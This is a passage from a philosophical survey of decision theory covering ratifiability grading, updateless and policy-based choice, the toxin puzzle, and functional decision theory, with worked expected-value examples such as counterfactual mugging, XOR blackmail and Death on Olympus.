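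Wolfgang Schwarz defends CDT in a similar way. He thinks a rational agent facing the button would become undecided about what to do and unsure whether she is a psychopath, so it is misleading to say that CDT recommends pressing. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that Arntzenius's solution relies on miscalculating expected utilities in many of these cases, and tentatively prefers Joyce's. Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both solutions because they think deliberation should end with the agent settling on an option.

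Egan's case is interesting because his readers think that Paul should leave the button alone. Joyce's reply corrects Egan's account of what CDT recommends, but Joyce still permits Paul to press the button, even though Paul knows that once he decides to press, he will value pressing at −89.

### Grading acts that are not ratifiable

A natural way to recover that judgement is to ask how badly each act fails the test of ratifiability. David Barnett and Dmitri Gallow both start here. Gallow distinguishes two kinds of news that an act can bring. One-boxing is good news about what the world has already provided, and he agrees with causal theorists that this gives no reason to one-box. But an act can also bring news about how much good it would itself do compared with the alternative, and Gallow thinks that the agent should take this into account. He measures it by

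I(A, B) = U(A | A) − U(B | A)

I(A, B) is how much better A would be than B, supposing the agent does A. An act A is ratifiable if I(A, B) is at least 0 for every alternative B. With only two acts, Barnett and Gallow both rank A above B if I(A, B) is greater than I(B, A).

For Paul, the figure is −89 for pressing and −10 for refraining, so he should refrain. In the asymmetric Damascus case, it is −100 − 1,000 = −1,100 for going to Aleppo and 0 − 900 = −900 for staying, so the agent should stay and save the cost of the journey. In Newcomb's problem, it is $1,000 for two-boxing and −$1,000 for one-boxing, so the rule keeps the causal theorist's answer. The rule also agrees with most people's intuitions about the button, and the agent can apply it without knowing how likely she is to choose each act. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, had already tried to accommodate Egan's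 cases while staying as close as possible to CDT. His rule measures acts against a benchmark, and Barnett showed that it agrees with Barnett's own rule when there are two acts and the benchmark is an average.

Barnett's version can produce cyclic preferences when there are three acts. In Gallow's example, the agent may take one of three boxes, P, Q and R. If the predictor expected P, he put $50 in R. If he expected Q, he put $150 in P, and if he expected R, he put $100 in Q. He is right 80% of the time, and his mistakes are split evenly between the other two boxes. The difference I(A, B) − I(B, A) measures how strongly the rule favours A over B. The rule favours P over Q by 115, Q over R by 80, and R over P by 15. Barnett, who compares acts only in pairs, recognises that his rule leads to such cycles. Gallow thinks cyclic preferences are irrational and adapts a method from voting theory to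 remove them. The agent lists her pairwise preferences from strongest to weakest and strikes out any that would complete a cycle with those above it. Here she strikes out the preference for R over P and takes P.

Gallow's repair has its own difficulties. If all three prizes are $100, the rule favours P over Q, Q over R, and R over P by the same amount. The agent's final ranking then depends on the arbitrary order in which she lists the boxes, and any of the three can rank first.

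The rule can also favour a causally dominated act. In Spencer and Wells's button case, right-handed presses earn a $5 bonus but are much easier to predict. The rule favours each right-handed press over the left-handed press of the same button by only 10, but favours each left-handed press over the right-handed press of the other button by 70. The stronger preferences go on the list first, so a left-handed press ranks highest. Gallow admits that his rule sometimes recommends dominated acts, but argues that it does so where those acts seem rational. Spencer and Wells would agree that a left-handed press is rational here, but a causal theorist who thinks dominated acts are never rational cannot accept the rule.

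Another objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to Spencer, is that grading can forbid the act an agent is going to perform even when that act has better prospects than any alternative. Gallow's own example illustrates this. A fairy godmother leaves a cake worth 10 in whichever city she expects the agent to visit, and she is right about 90% of visitors to Damascus and 60% of visitors to Aleppo. Gallow's measure is 9 − 1 = 8 for Damascus and 6 − 4 = 2 for Aleppo, so his rule recommends Damascus. But suppose the agent is already certain that she will go to Aleppo. She should then think that the cake is probably there, yet the rule tells her to go to Damascus.

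Gallow replies that she is not bound by her present expectation. She is free to form an intention to go to Damascus, and once she has, even CDT will approve of her going. He finds it incoherent to permit each step but forbid taking both. The reply is persuasive if her expectation is merely an intention she can drop, but weaker if her certainty rests on good evidence about how she behaves. The godmother may have used the same evidence, and changing her mind now will not move the cake.

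## Choosing a policy in advance instead of an act

In the problems so far, the agent chooses without seeing what the predictor has done. EDT and CDT can recommend different acts in these problems because the agent's act is evidence about something she can't see, such as the contents of the opaque box. Once she has seen it, her act is no longer evidence about it, and the two theories recommend the same act. Sometimes that act leaves her far worse off than she could have been, because the predictor has forecast how she would react to what she now sees. Several philosophers and programmers have concluded that she should stop evaluating acts one at a time and instead choose a policy, which is a plan that assigns an act to every observation she might make. They think she should work out which policy would have been best before she saw anything, and then carry it out.

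### The hitchhiker, the transparent boxes and the mugging

Derek Parfit imagined a hitchhiker who is dying in the desert when a driver offers her a lift to the city in return for money on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal once they get there, but he is very good at telling whether people are lying. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, he detects lies with 99% accuracy and wants $1,000, and dying is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000.

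Suppose that she has reached the city. CDT recommends keeping the money, since paying now can't cause a rescue that has already happened. EDT recommends the same. As Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* explains, an EDT agent who is already safe and finds herself refusing to pay will conclude only that the driver misread her face. But if she could foresee all this in the desert, she couldn't honestly say that she would pay, and the driver would probably have left her there. The two policies have these values:

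Paying: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

Not paying: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem (2006) has nearly the same structure. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor has put the million in the second box if and only if it expected the agent to leave the thousand behind on seeing both boxes full. EDT and CDT both recommend taking everything in sight. At 99% accuracy, and assuming that the agent always takes the thousand when the other box is empty, the policies have these values:

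One-boxing when both are full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Two-boxing when both are full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Yudkowsky and Soares observe that some philosophers would pay the driver yet take both transparent boxes, although the two problems are equivalent. They suspect the framing explains this, since cheating the driver means betraying someone who saved your life. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, he found that few of the one-boxers accepted EDT. Many agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also supported one-boxing with transparent boxes. They thought it was worth being committed to one-boxing because that would make the million likely to be there.

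The most extreme case comes from Vladimir Nesov, who introduced it in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A predictor whom the agent has every reason to trust tells her that it has just tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have given her $10,000, provided it forecast that she would hand over $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and the predictor asks for the $100. Nothing else will ever come of her answer. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

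0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. EDT and CDT both recommend refusing, because the agent knows that the coin landed tails.

Paying the mugger is harder to accept than paying the driver or leaving the thousand behind. The hitchhiker who pays has survived, and the agent who leaves the thousand gets a million. The agent who pays the mugger loses $100 and gets nothing in return, so someone could consistently pay the driver and refuse the mugger.

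### Ranking policies by prior beliefs

The three calculations apply the same rule:

V(π) = Σ P(o | π) × u(o)

Here π is a policy, o is a possible outcome, and P(o | π) is the probability of that outcome if the agent follows π, judged by the beliefs she held before her observations. She finds the policy π* with the highest value and, on observing x, does π*(x). Her observations determine which part of the policy she carries out, but she still gives weight to outcomes they have ruled out, so people call this updateless choice.

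Ranking whole plans is not enough, as one of Schwarz's examples shows. An agent can go through a left-hand door to a box containing $7, or through a right-hand door to a room with a black box and a white box, of which she may take one. A psychologist has worked out which of the two she would take in that room, and has put $10 in that box and nothing in the other. The agent has no idea which box she would take. A causal theorist who holds the forecast fixed values "go right and take black" at 0.5 × $10 = $5, and "go right and take white" at the same amount, so the best plan is to go left for $7. But if she went right, she would take the box the psychologist expected her to take and get $10. Going right is therefore the better first step, even though the best plan starts with going left. The conflict disappears if the forecast varies with the plan, since both right-hand plans are then worth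 $10. A policy theory needs an account of what varies with the policy, as well as an instruction to choose one.

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) gives an answer that models the agent as a computer program, S. S receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. Dai treats the world as a larger program that calls S at various points. To evaluate Y, S works out how the larger program would run if S returned Y whenever it received X. In the mugging, the larger program calls S on the branch where the predictor asks for money, and on the other branch runs the predictor's routine, which calculates what S would have returned if asked. S still considers the second branch when the request arrives, so each branch keeps its original probability of one half.

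Evidence still affects what an agent does under a policy chosen in advance. Dai also considers a program that must output the probability of drawing a red ball from an urn containing five red and five white balls, as someone removes them one by one. To score well on average, the program should always output the proportion of remaining balls that are red, as would an agent who updated on each draw. Choosing a policy in advance and updating give different outputs when the output for one input affects what happens on branches where that input never arrives.

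### Why single acts are not enough

In 2010 Dai found a flaw in this first version, which looked for the best output for the given input alone. In Dai's example, a predictor tells the agent that it has copied her and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees her own number and chooses A or B without communicating with the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10, and otherwise they get nothing.

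Copy 1 considers what choosing A would imply about copy 2's choice. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both options are worth nothing. If it implies that copy 2 chooses B, then choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses A, and both options are worth $10. The options tie in either case, so copy 1 may as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons in the same way and also chooses A.

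The repaired version sets the number aside and compares all four policies. Choosing A on both numbers is worth nothing, and so is choosing B on both. "A on 1 and B on 2" is worth $10 to each copy, and so is "B on 1 and A on 2". These two policies tie, but both copies are running the same program and break the tie in the same way. Each then looks at her number and does her part. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the repaired rule formally:

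EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here f is a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, E is a possible history of the worlds the program cares about, and M(f, E) is the program's credence in that history if it implements f. The program does this calculation without using its input, then looks up the output that the best mapping assigns to that input.

The repair means that applying the rule takes far more computation. An agent who makes ten yes-or-no observations before choosing between two acts could see 1,024 different sequences, so she has 2 to the power of 1,024 policies to compare, a number with 309 digits. No agent could check them all one by one, so in practice the rule serves more as a standard for judging choices than as a method for making them.

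### What keeps an agent to her plan

Philosophers had been defending similar ideas since the 1980s, usually for people rather than programs. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier contrasted two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever benefits her most at the time. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate with her, even when she could gain by cheating them. Other people can partly tell which disposition someone has, so constrained maximisers get more offers of cooperation and tend to do better. Gauthier concluded that being a constrained maximiser is rational, and that acting on a rational disposition is itself rational.

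Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) is about plans that unfold over time. A "sophisticated" agent predicts what she will want to do later and considers only plans she will be willing to complete. As a hitchhiker, she foresees that she won't want to pay, so she concludes that she can't honestly promise to. A "resolute" agent adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and later follows it because she adopted it. McClennen argued that resolute agents do better by their own standards, since sophisticated agents miss good opportunities or have to spend resources on binding themselves to a plan.

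Neither view obviously requires paying the mugger. In the 1990s Gauthier proposed that an agent should continue with a plan only if she can expect to do better by continuing than she would have done had she never adopted it. Paying passes this test for the hitchhiker, because without the plan she would probably be dead. Paying the mugger $100 fails it, because without the plan the coin would have landed the same way and the agent would have kept her money.

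Christopher Meacham's cohesive expected utility theory (2010) goes further by having the agent choose one comprehensive strategy for every decision problem she could ever face. She evaluates each strategy using the credences she ought to have had before receiving any evidence. Meacham finds it regrettable when a decision theory's followers act differently from how they would have bound themselves to act, given the chance. The theory can use either a causal or an evidential reading of what would follow from each strategy.

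Two further theories try to get the benefits of policies from causation alone. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that causal decision theorists should one-box. He uses "reflexive" models, which include the agent's decision situation (her beliefs, desires and intentions) as a cause of her act. In Newcomb's problem, this situation also causes the prediction. When Spohn simplifies the model so that she can use it to choose, he leaves out the decision situation and draws an arrow from the act to the prediction. The arrow represents the omitted common cause, not an effect of the act on the past.

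The other theory is policy-based causal decision theory, which comes from S. A. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*. (This is not the David Barnett who proposed grading acts that are not ratifiable.) The agent draws the same causal graph as an ordinary CDT agent, but imagines setting a different part of it. Instead of setting her act, she sets her policy, which causes both the act and the forecast:

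Value of a = Σ Cr(o | do(policy = "do a in this problem")) × u(o)

The "do" marks the part of the graph that the agent sets. One-boxing then has the higher value because being a one-boxer causes the predictor to fill the box. She also smokes in the lesion case, because being a smoker doesn't cause the lesion.

In this theory, the policy must be a physical object. Barnett identifies it with the earliest thing that faithfully implements the agent's way of deciding, such as a program's original source code or some collection of neurons in a person. This has odd results when twins play a prisoner's dilemma. If a professor writes a complete decision algorithm on a whiteboard and two students each build an agent from it, the writing on the board is both agents' policy, and each should cooperate. If the professor only tells the students to use their favourite decision theory, and they happen to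 write the same algorithm, the agents have separate policies, neither of which causes the other, so each should defect. Functional decision theory treats both pairs alike, because its agents consider what follows from the output of the function they share.

Barnett also worries that the theory might recommend that the smoker abstain, because a lesion that makes people want to smoke could count as part of the mechanism that implements their policy. Barnett thinks the lesion only influences the policy, but admits that where to draw this line looks arbitrary.

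### The toxin puzzle

A plan helps the hitchhiker only if she can sincerely intend to carry it out. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) casts doubt on whether she can. A billionaire will pay the agent $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. She would receive the money hours before she was due to drink, and would then be free to change her mind.

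She has an excellent reason to form the intention but, once the money has arrived, no apparent reason to drink. Kavka concluded that a rational person who understands the offer can't win the money, because she knows she won't drink, and nobody can intend to do what they know they won't do. If she values the million at 100 and the illness at −10, she would get 100 by intending to drink and then not drinking, 90 by intending to drink and drinking, and 0 by doing neither. Kavka thinks she can get only the 0. Gauthier agreed that she can't get the 100, but thought she could get the 90. In his view, if she forms the intention as part of the best course available to her, it is rational to drink the following afternoon. Drinking is also rational in Spohn's reflexive models.

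Kavka's argument assumes that only the good or bad effects of drinking could give an agent a reason to drink. A resolute agent rejects this assumption. She will drink because she planned to, so she can intend to drink without deceiving herself. Her position is consistent, but that doesn't show that the plan gives her a good reason to drink once she has the money.

The puzzle also shows that the figure of −$990,000 for not paying assumes the hitchhiker knows herself too well to honestly expect to pay and then change her mind. The billionaire pays for an intention, not for an accurate forecast of the act. If the agent could sincerely intend at midnight to drink and reliably change her mind at noon, that would be her best policy, and it would earn her 100. Likewise, a hitchhiker who honestly expected to pay and then changed her mind in the city would get her lift for nothing.

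### A central bank whose policy the public forecasts

In their 1977 paper *Rules Rather than Discretion*, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott found the same difficulty in economic policy. They discuss a government that wants low inflation and low unemployment. Workers and firms agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If inflation turns out higher, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and employment rises for a while. If they forecast it correctly, inflation doesn't raise employment.

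A simple model with invented numbers shows what goes wrong. The central bank's utility is 4 × (actual inflation − expected inflation) − ½ × (actual inflation)², with inflation in percentage points. The first term is the benefit of surprising the public, and the second is the harm from inflation.

| | Public expects 0% | Public expects 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Bank chooses 0% | 0 | −16 |
| Bank chooses 4% | 8 | −8 |

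Whatever the public expects, 4% is the bank's best choice among all possible rates. A public that understands the bank will therefore expect 4%, and the bank ends up with −8. If the bank had followed a policy of 0% and the public had forecast that, the bank would have ended up with 0. This is the payoff structure of Newcomb's problem, but wage agreements are often public, so the bank can know what people expect before it acts. Its position is therefore more like the version with transparent boxes, and switching from CDT to EDT would not help.

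Kydland and Prescott gave another example. If the government will build dams to protect any houses on a flood plain, people will build houses there. It would be better if nobody did, but a government that decides case by case can't prevent it, because protecting houses that already exist is worth the money.

These cases show that the problem also arises outside stories about aliens and mind-readers, but they give weaker support to the idea that an agent should simply act on the best policy. Kydland and Prescott's remedy was to bind the government by making its rules simple and hard to change. For example, they suggested that legislated changes might take effect only after two years. A real central bank also deals with the public again next year, so keeping inflation low now can lower the inflation people expect later. This gives a CDT agent an ordinary causal reason for restraint, which the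 hitchhiker in the city lacks.

### Being bound and acting as if bound

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent doesn't need to bind herself to an act in advance. An EDT or CDT agent who knew she was about to face the transparent boxes would precommit to one-boxing by taking some step that bound her to it. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. Precommitment takes foresight and often money, and an agent can save both by simply acting as she would have bound herself to act. In the mugging, she can't bind herself at all, because she first hears of the offer after the coin has landed. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes EDT and CDT as dynamically inconsistent in this case, because their followers would have agreed to the deal if asked beforehand.

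The principle is false as a general claim, as Barnett shows with an example developed from a suggestion by the philosopher Hilary Greaves. A year's gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. Last year she could have registered in advance for a $100 discount, and doing so and then joining would have left her $50 better off. She can't remember whether she registered. Let p be her credence that she did. Joining is now worth

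p × $50 + (1 − p) × (−$50) = $100p − $50

so she should join only if p is at least 0.5. Registering was certainly the right precommitment, but she would be foolish to behave as though she had made it when she probably hadn't.

Barnett's theory avoids this mistake by counting two policies as different only if they differ on the act the agent is now choosing. The agent's policy of joining therefore leaves open whether she registered. A critic could object that this restriction is arbitrary, since "register and then join" is also a policy, and the best one. Barnett replies that if the agent is unsure what she did, her present policy can't have controlled her past act. This reply doesn't undermine the case for paying the driver or for one-boxing, because the driver's decision depended on a forecast of what the hitchhiker would do, whereas the gym didn't forecast whether the agent would join.

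A more serious objection applies even when there is a predictor. Schwarz stresses that binding oneself, in the sense that matters here, turns one's future self into an automaton that executes the plan and no longer decides on the basis of its information and goals. Everyone agrees that an agent who can bind herself before the forecast should do so. But an agent who isn't bound still has a decision to make, and she can no longer gain the advantages of having been bound. Parfit resisted Gauthier for a similar reason. It can be rational to take a drug that makes you behave irrationally for a while if that protects you from a robber, but this doesn't make what you do under its influence rational. In the transparent case, Schwarz finds it strange to treat the million as if it depended on the agent's choice when she can see it in front of her.

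Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a theory can hardly be the correct account of rational choice if, by its own standards, its followers should stop using it. A CDT agent who could change how she decides would do so for future problems with predictors, but not for those where the predictor has already made its forecast. They report that Joyce and Simon Burgess accept this result and consider such inconsistency over time rational. The result is less damaging to CDT than it sounds, because a person might have good reason to take a pill that made her believe something false, if someone paid her enough, and that wouldn't count against the evidence for the truth. Yudkowsky and Soares's reply is strongest for an agent who can't bind herself and expects to meet many predictors, because she would repeatedly lose a lot by following CDT instead of their theory.

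A symmetrical version of the mugging is a better example for the policy theorist, because it avoids the objection that the agent pays for a benefit she could only have received had the coin landed differently. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for $100 and then pays $10,000 if the agent would have handed over $100 on the other result. An agent who pays in both cases gains $9,900, and one who refuses in both gets nothing. CDT still recommends refusing. EDT may not, since the agent's paying on heads is strong evidence that she would have paid on tails. If the predictor asked for $200 on tails, that evidence would be weaker, but always paying would still gain her at least $9,800.

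*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests a way to keep the recommendations while giving up the claim that they are part of decision theory. On this view, someone who pays the driver or the mugger is doing something like cooperating with her past self. This makes paying easier to understand, but the case for paying then depends on how much the agent cares about such cooperation. The driver will notice that a hitchhiker who doesn't care about it at all has no reason to pay.

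Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to the value of information. Economists commonly assume that a rational agent never expects free information to make her worse off, yet an EDT agent would pay not to see what is in the second box. A policy-based agent wouldn't, because she has already settled what to do if she sees it full. However, the assumption is doubtful. I. J. Good published a well-known proof of it in 1967, which compares choosing now with learning the answer to some question and then choosing from the same acts. Schwarz thinks its conclusion is clearly false. For instance, if a predictor gives $1,000 to everyone it expects to leave an envelope sealed, opening the envelope can be a bad idea under any policy theory. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is stronger when the information would harm the agent only by changing her mind. Even then, it counts against EDT but not CDT, since a CDT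 agent takes both boxes whether or not she has seen inside them.

### Which beliefs to optimise from

A policy theorist who ignores what she has since learned must choose a set of earlier beliefs to reason from. Nesov's calculation uses a probability of one half for heads. More generally, if the agent's prior credence in heads is h, paying is the better policy when

h × $10,000 > (1 − h) × $100

that is, when h is above about 0.0099. The exact figure hardly matters, then, as long as heads was a live possibility. But Nesov stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so that it would land tails in nearly every world like ours. An agent who had known enough physics from the start would have given heads almost no credence and refused. The one half comes from ignorance that the agent no longer has, and *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) raises the question of why it should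 still guide her.

A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* soon sharpened the problem by proposing a second predictor, which asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the first. Suppose that, before meeting either predictor, an agent assigns probability p to meeting the second and 1 − p to meeting the first. A policy of paying is then worth (1 − p) × $4,950 in expectation, and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000. Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33.

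If the agent ignores the second predictor because she has now met the first, she is updating on what she has observed. If she may update on which predictor she has met, she needs a reason why she may not also update on how the coin landed. Other readers replied that a predictor who rewards refusers is no more likely than one who rewards payers, so the two cancel out. This may well be right, but it is a claim about the agent's prior, and the theory doesn't help to check it.

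Meacham goes back as far as possible, to the credences an agent should have with no evidence at all. Every agent should start with the same credences only if there is a single correct set, and philosophers who deny that there is one must let the right policy depend on the credences each agent happened to start with. Barnett objects that going back so far is also unnecessary. To explain one-boxing, an agent needs to consider what her policy caused at an earlier time, and she can do that with her present knowledge.

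Barnett therefore lets the agent use what she knows now, except for observations of events that happened after her policy came into existence and before she acts. An agent who follows this rule pays both the driver and the mugger. Barnett concedes that there is no compelling argument for paying the mugger, and defends the rule by its success with the hitchhiker. But only the hitchhiker gains anything by paying, so someone who rejects the mugger's request has no reason to find this defense persuasive.

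The rule also makes the answer depend on when a program was finished. Suppose an engineer finishes one program on Monday, the predictor tosses its coin on Tuesday, and the engineer finishes an identical program from scratch on Wednesday. The rule requires the first program to pay, ignoring the result of the toss. It seems to allow the second to consider the result and refuse, although both programs have the same code and get the same offer.

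An agent who follows the rule must also judge what kind of predictor she faces. A dishonest psychologist might keep tossing the coin until it landed tails and only then ask for money. Barnett rightly says that this is a different decision problem, in which the best policy is to refuse. But an honest psychologist would make the same request, so the agent has to estimate how likely each kind of psychologist was before he spoke to her.

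## Functional decision theory and its critics

Barnett's rule can give identical programs different advice because it treats a policy as a physical object that begins to exist on a particular day. Functional decision theory (FDT) avoids this by evaluating the output of a mathematical function. A function has no date or location, and any number of brains or programs can compute it. Yudkowsky and Soares think an agent should ask which output of her decision procedure would have the best results, and act on the answer.

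### Two calculators and one sum

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both working out 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees one display 7336 can be nearly certain that the other will too. The displays match because both calculators are computing the same sum, not because either affects the other. The inference could still be wrong, since either calculator might malfunction.

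When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each "subjunctively depends" on that function. So does the behaviour of a system that contains an accurate model of the function. The predictor in Newcomb's problem therefore doesn't have to be a copy of the agent, as long as it accurately represents how she decides. Her choice and the prediction will then agree unless something has gone wrong.

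Subjunctive dependence is broader than causation. Any two calculators on Earth probably share some causal history, but a calculator built by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently would give the same answer too. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe writes down whatever a calculator displays, what she writes depends on the display both causally and subjunctively.

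In functional decision theory, correlation alone doesn't make one thing depend on another. Suppose a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the one in Paris had been green, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a lesion that correlates with smoking the same way, because the lesion doesn't compute the smoker's decision.

### The formulas for CDT and FDT

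Yudkowsky and Soares write the two rules in the same form:

CDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P stands for the agent's credences, G for a graph of what depends on what, x for her observations, V for the utility she receives, and E for expected value. As in Barnett's theory, the agent sets the node marked "do", recalculates everything downstream of it, and leaves the rest unchanged.

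The formulas differ in which node she sets. A CDT agent sets her physical act. An FDT agent sets the output of her decision function, and her graph has arrows from that output to everything that computes or models the function. For Newcomb's problem it looks like this:

Output of the decision function → act → payoff

Output of the decision function → forecast → contents of the opaque box → payoff

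The formulas also use observations differently. A CDT agent conditions on what she has seen, so she gives no weight to states that her observations rule out. An FDT agent treats her observations as the input to her decision function, so they determine which node she sets. If she sees a full box, for example, she sets her output for a full box. This is why she leaves the thousand dollars behind in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, even though she can see the million.

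The second formula refers to itself, since the agent's model contains a node for the calculation she is carrying out. This is harmless, because she can represent the result of a calculation before she knows it, and a program can contain an accurate description of itself. The theory also takes the graph as given, which is a more serious gap. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. The agent must also suppose something logically impossible, that a fixed function gives an output it does not give, and there is no settled account of how to reason from such a supposition.

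### Why the same rule one-boxes and smokes

In Newcomb's problem, the FDT agent evaluates each option by setting her output to it in her model. The opaque box has a 99% chance of being full if her output is one-boxing and a 1% chance if it is two-boxing. The expected values are $990,000 and $11,000, the same as under EDT, so she one-boxes. Unlike an EDT agent, she can make this comparison even if she is already certain of what she will do.

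By the end of this reasoning, the FDT agent is almost sure that she will one-box, and so almost sure that the opaque box is full. She still doesn't switch to taking both boxes, because to evaluate that option she has to set her output to two-boxing, and in that scenario the opaque box is probably empty.

The smoking lesion needs a different graph, because the cancer doesn't depend on the agent's decision function. In Yudkowsky and Soares's model, smoking is worth $1,000 to an agent with the lesion and −$1 to an agent without it. Different desires give the decision function different inputs, so the graph has one output node for each set of desires, and the agent can't tell which of the two she is setting. Suppose that she in fact has the lesion, that her credence in having it is p, and that she would refrain if she didn't have it. Her two options are worth:

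Smoking: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × $990,000

Refraining: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × $990,000

The $10,000 comes from the 1% chance of escaping cancer with the lesion, and the $990,000 from the 99% chance of escaping it without the lesion. Smoking is better by p × $1,000, with the factor of p included because the output she sets controls her act only if she has the lesion.

One formula therefore gives both answers, which Gibbard and Harper had thought impossible for a rational agent. But the answers differ only because the graph for Newcomb's problem has an arrow from the decision function to the forecast, while the other graph has no arrow from the decision function to the cancer. Someone who doubts that the forecast depends on the agent's decision in any sense that matters will reject the graph for Newcomb's problem, and the calculation gives her no reason to accept it.

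### A letter about termites

The smoking lesion is a weak counterexample to EDT because the tickle defence can answer it. Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on a problem that Soares and Benja Fallenstein described in 2015, called XOR blackmail. ("XOR" is a logical term for "one or the other but not both".)

An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether she would pay if she received a certain letter asking for $1,000. She then receives the letter, in which the predictor explains that it sent the letter only because either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and will refuse.

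An EDT agent pays. Given the letter, paying would be conclusive evidence that her house is sound and refusing would be conclusive evidence that it isn't, so she compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000. The tickle defence doesn't help, because even an agent who knows exactly how she makes decisions would still treat paying as evidence that the house is sound.

An FDT agent sets her output for the case in which she receives the letter. That output affects whether the letter comes, but not whether she has termites:

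| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Agent who would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Agent who would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

If her prior credence in termites is t, refusing is better by (1 − t) × $1,000. Suppose there are 1,000 agents who would pay and 1,000 who would refuse, with 100 infested houses in each group. Termites cost each group $100 million, but the predictor also collects $900,000 from the payers and nothing from the refusers.

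A CDT agent also refuses to pay, because paying won't get rid of termites. But if asked what would have happened had she paid, she answers that she would still have received the letter and still have had termites, which would mean that an infallible predictor had made a mistake. An FDT agent answers that the letter would never have come.

EDT has defenders even here. One of them, in the comments on *Found Paper*, a 2023 LessWrong post by the gears to ascension, argues that the letter's arrival is a given in the problem. That leaves only two possibilities, and paying goes with the better one. The commenter adds that, before any letter came, an EDT agent would willingly bind herself to refuse. Among people who receive the letter, payers lose far less than refusers, but the payers all have sound houses and the refusers all have infested ones, because the predictor chose whom to write to. Two-boxers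 similarly complain that one-boxers do better in Newcomb's problem because they are offered more money to begin with. An FDT supporter who accepts the complaint about termites but not the one about boxes is again relying on the claim that forecasts depend on her decision and termites don't.

### An act that CDT rules out

FDT reached an academic journal, *The Journal of Philosophy*, with *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020). Levinstein and Soares argue that EDT and CDT each face counterexamples and that FDT handles both sets. In one of the new cases, set out as "Death on Olympus" in a conference version of the paper (Soares and Levinstein, 2017), the best act is causally dominated.

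As before, Death has predicted where the agent will go and will be waiting there. The agent can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is worth $1,000 to her. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
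| Go to Aleppo | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Wherever Death is, either city is better than Olympus, so CDT rules out the climb. An agent who follows CDT goes to one of the cities, dies there and gets 0. An agent who follows FDT compares 0 for each city with 500 for Olympus, and climbs. Gallow's method for grading unratifiable acts also favours each city over Olympus, by 501. A causal theorist can still correctly point out that the climber, having met Death on Olympus, would have got 1,000 in either city, although nobody who goes to a city ever gets that amount.

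EDT also recommends climbing. Soares and Levinstein think it does so for the wrong reason, because it treats the link between the agent's choice and Death's location like any other correlation.

Their discussion of the psychopath button shows how much FDT's verdict depends on the graph. The reading they find most natural is that being a psychopath is a matter of what a person would do in various circumstances. Paul's decision function then determines whether he is a psychopath, and under FDT he should not press the button. But they acknowledge that one could instead draw the graph so that being a psychopath partly controls what he does. The FDT formula can't determine which graph is right.

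### Choosing an act or choosing a policy

The FDT formula above selects an act for the observation the agent has actually made. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which she sets a whole policy and then does what it assigns to her observation:

FDT(P, G) = the policy π that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G) = π))

They use the simpler version in their paper because they think the two versions give different answers only in problems with several agents. Dai's example of the two numbered copies is one such problem. In November 2026, a LessWrong user described a larger one that exposes a gap in the policy version as well.

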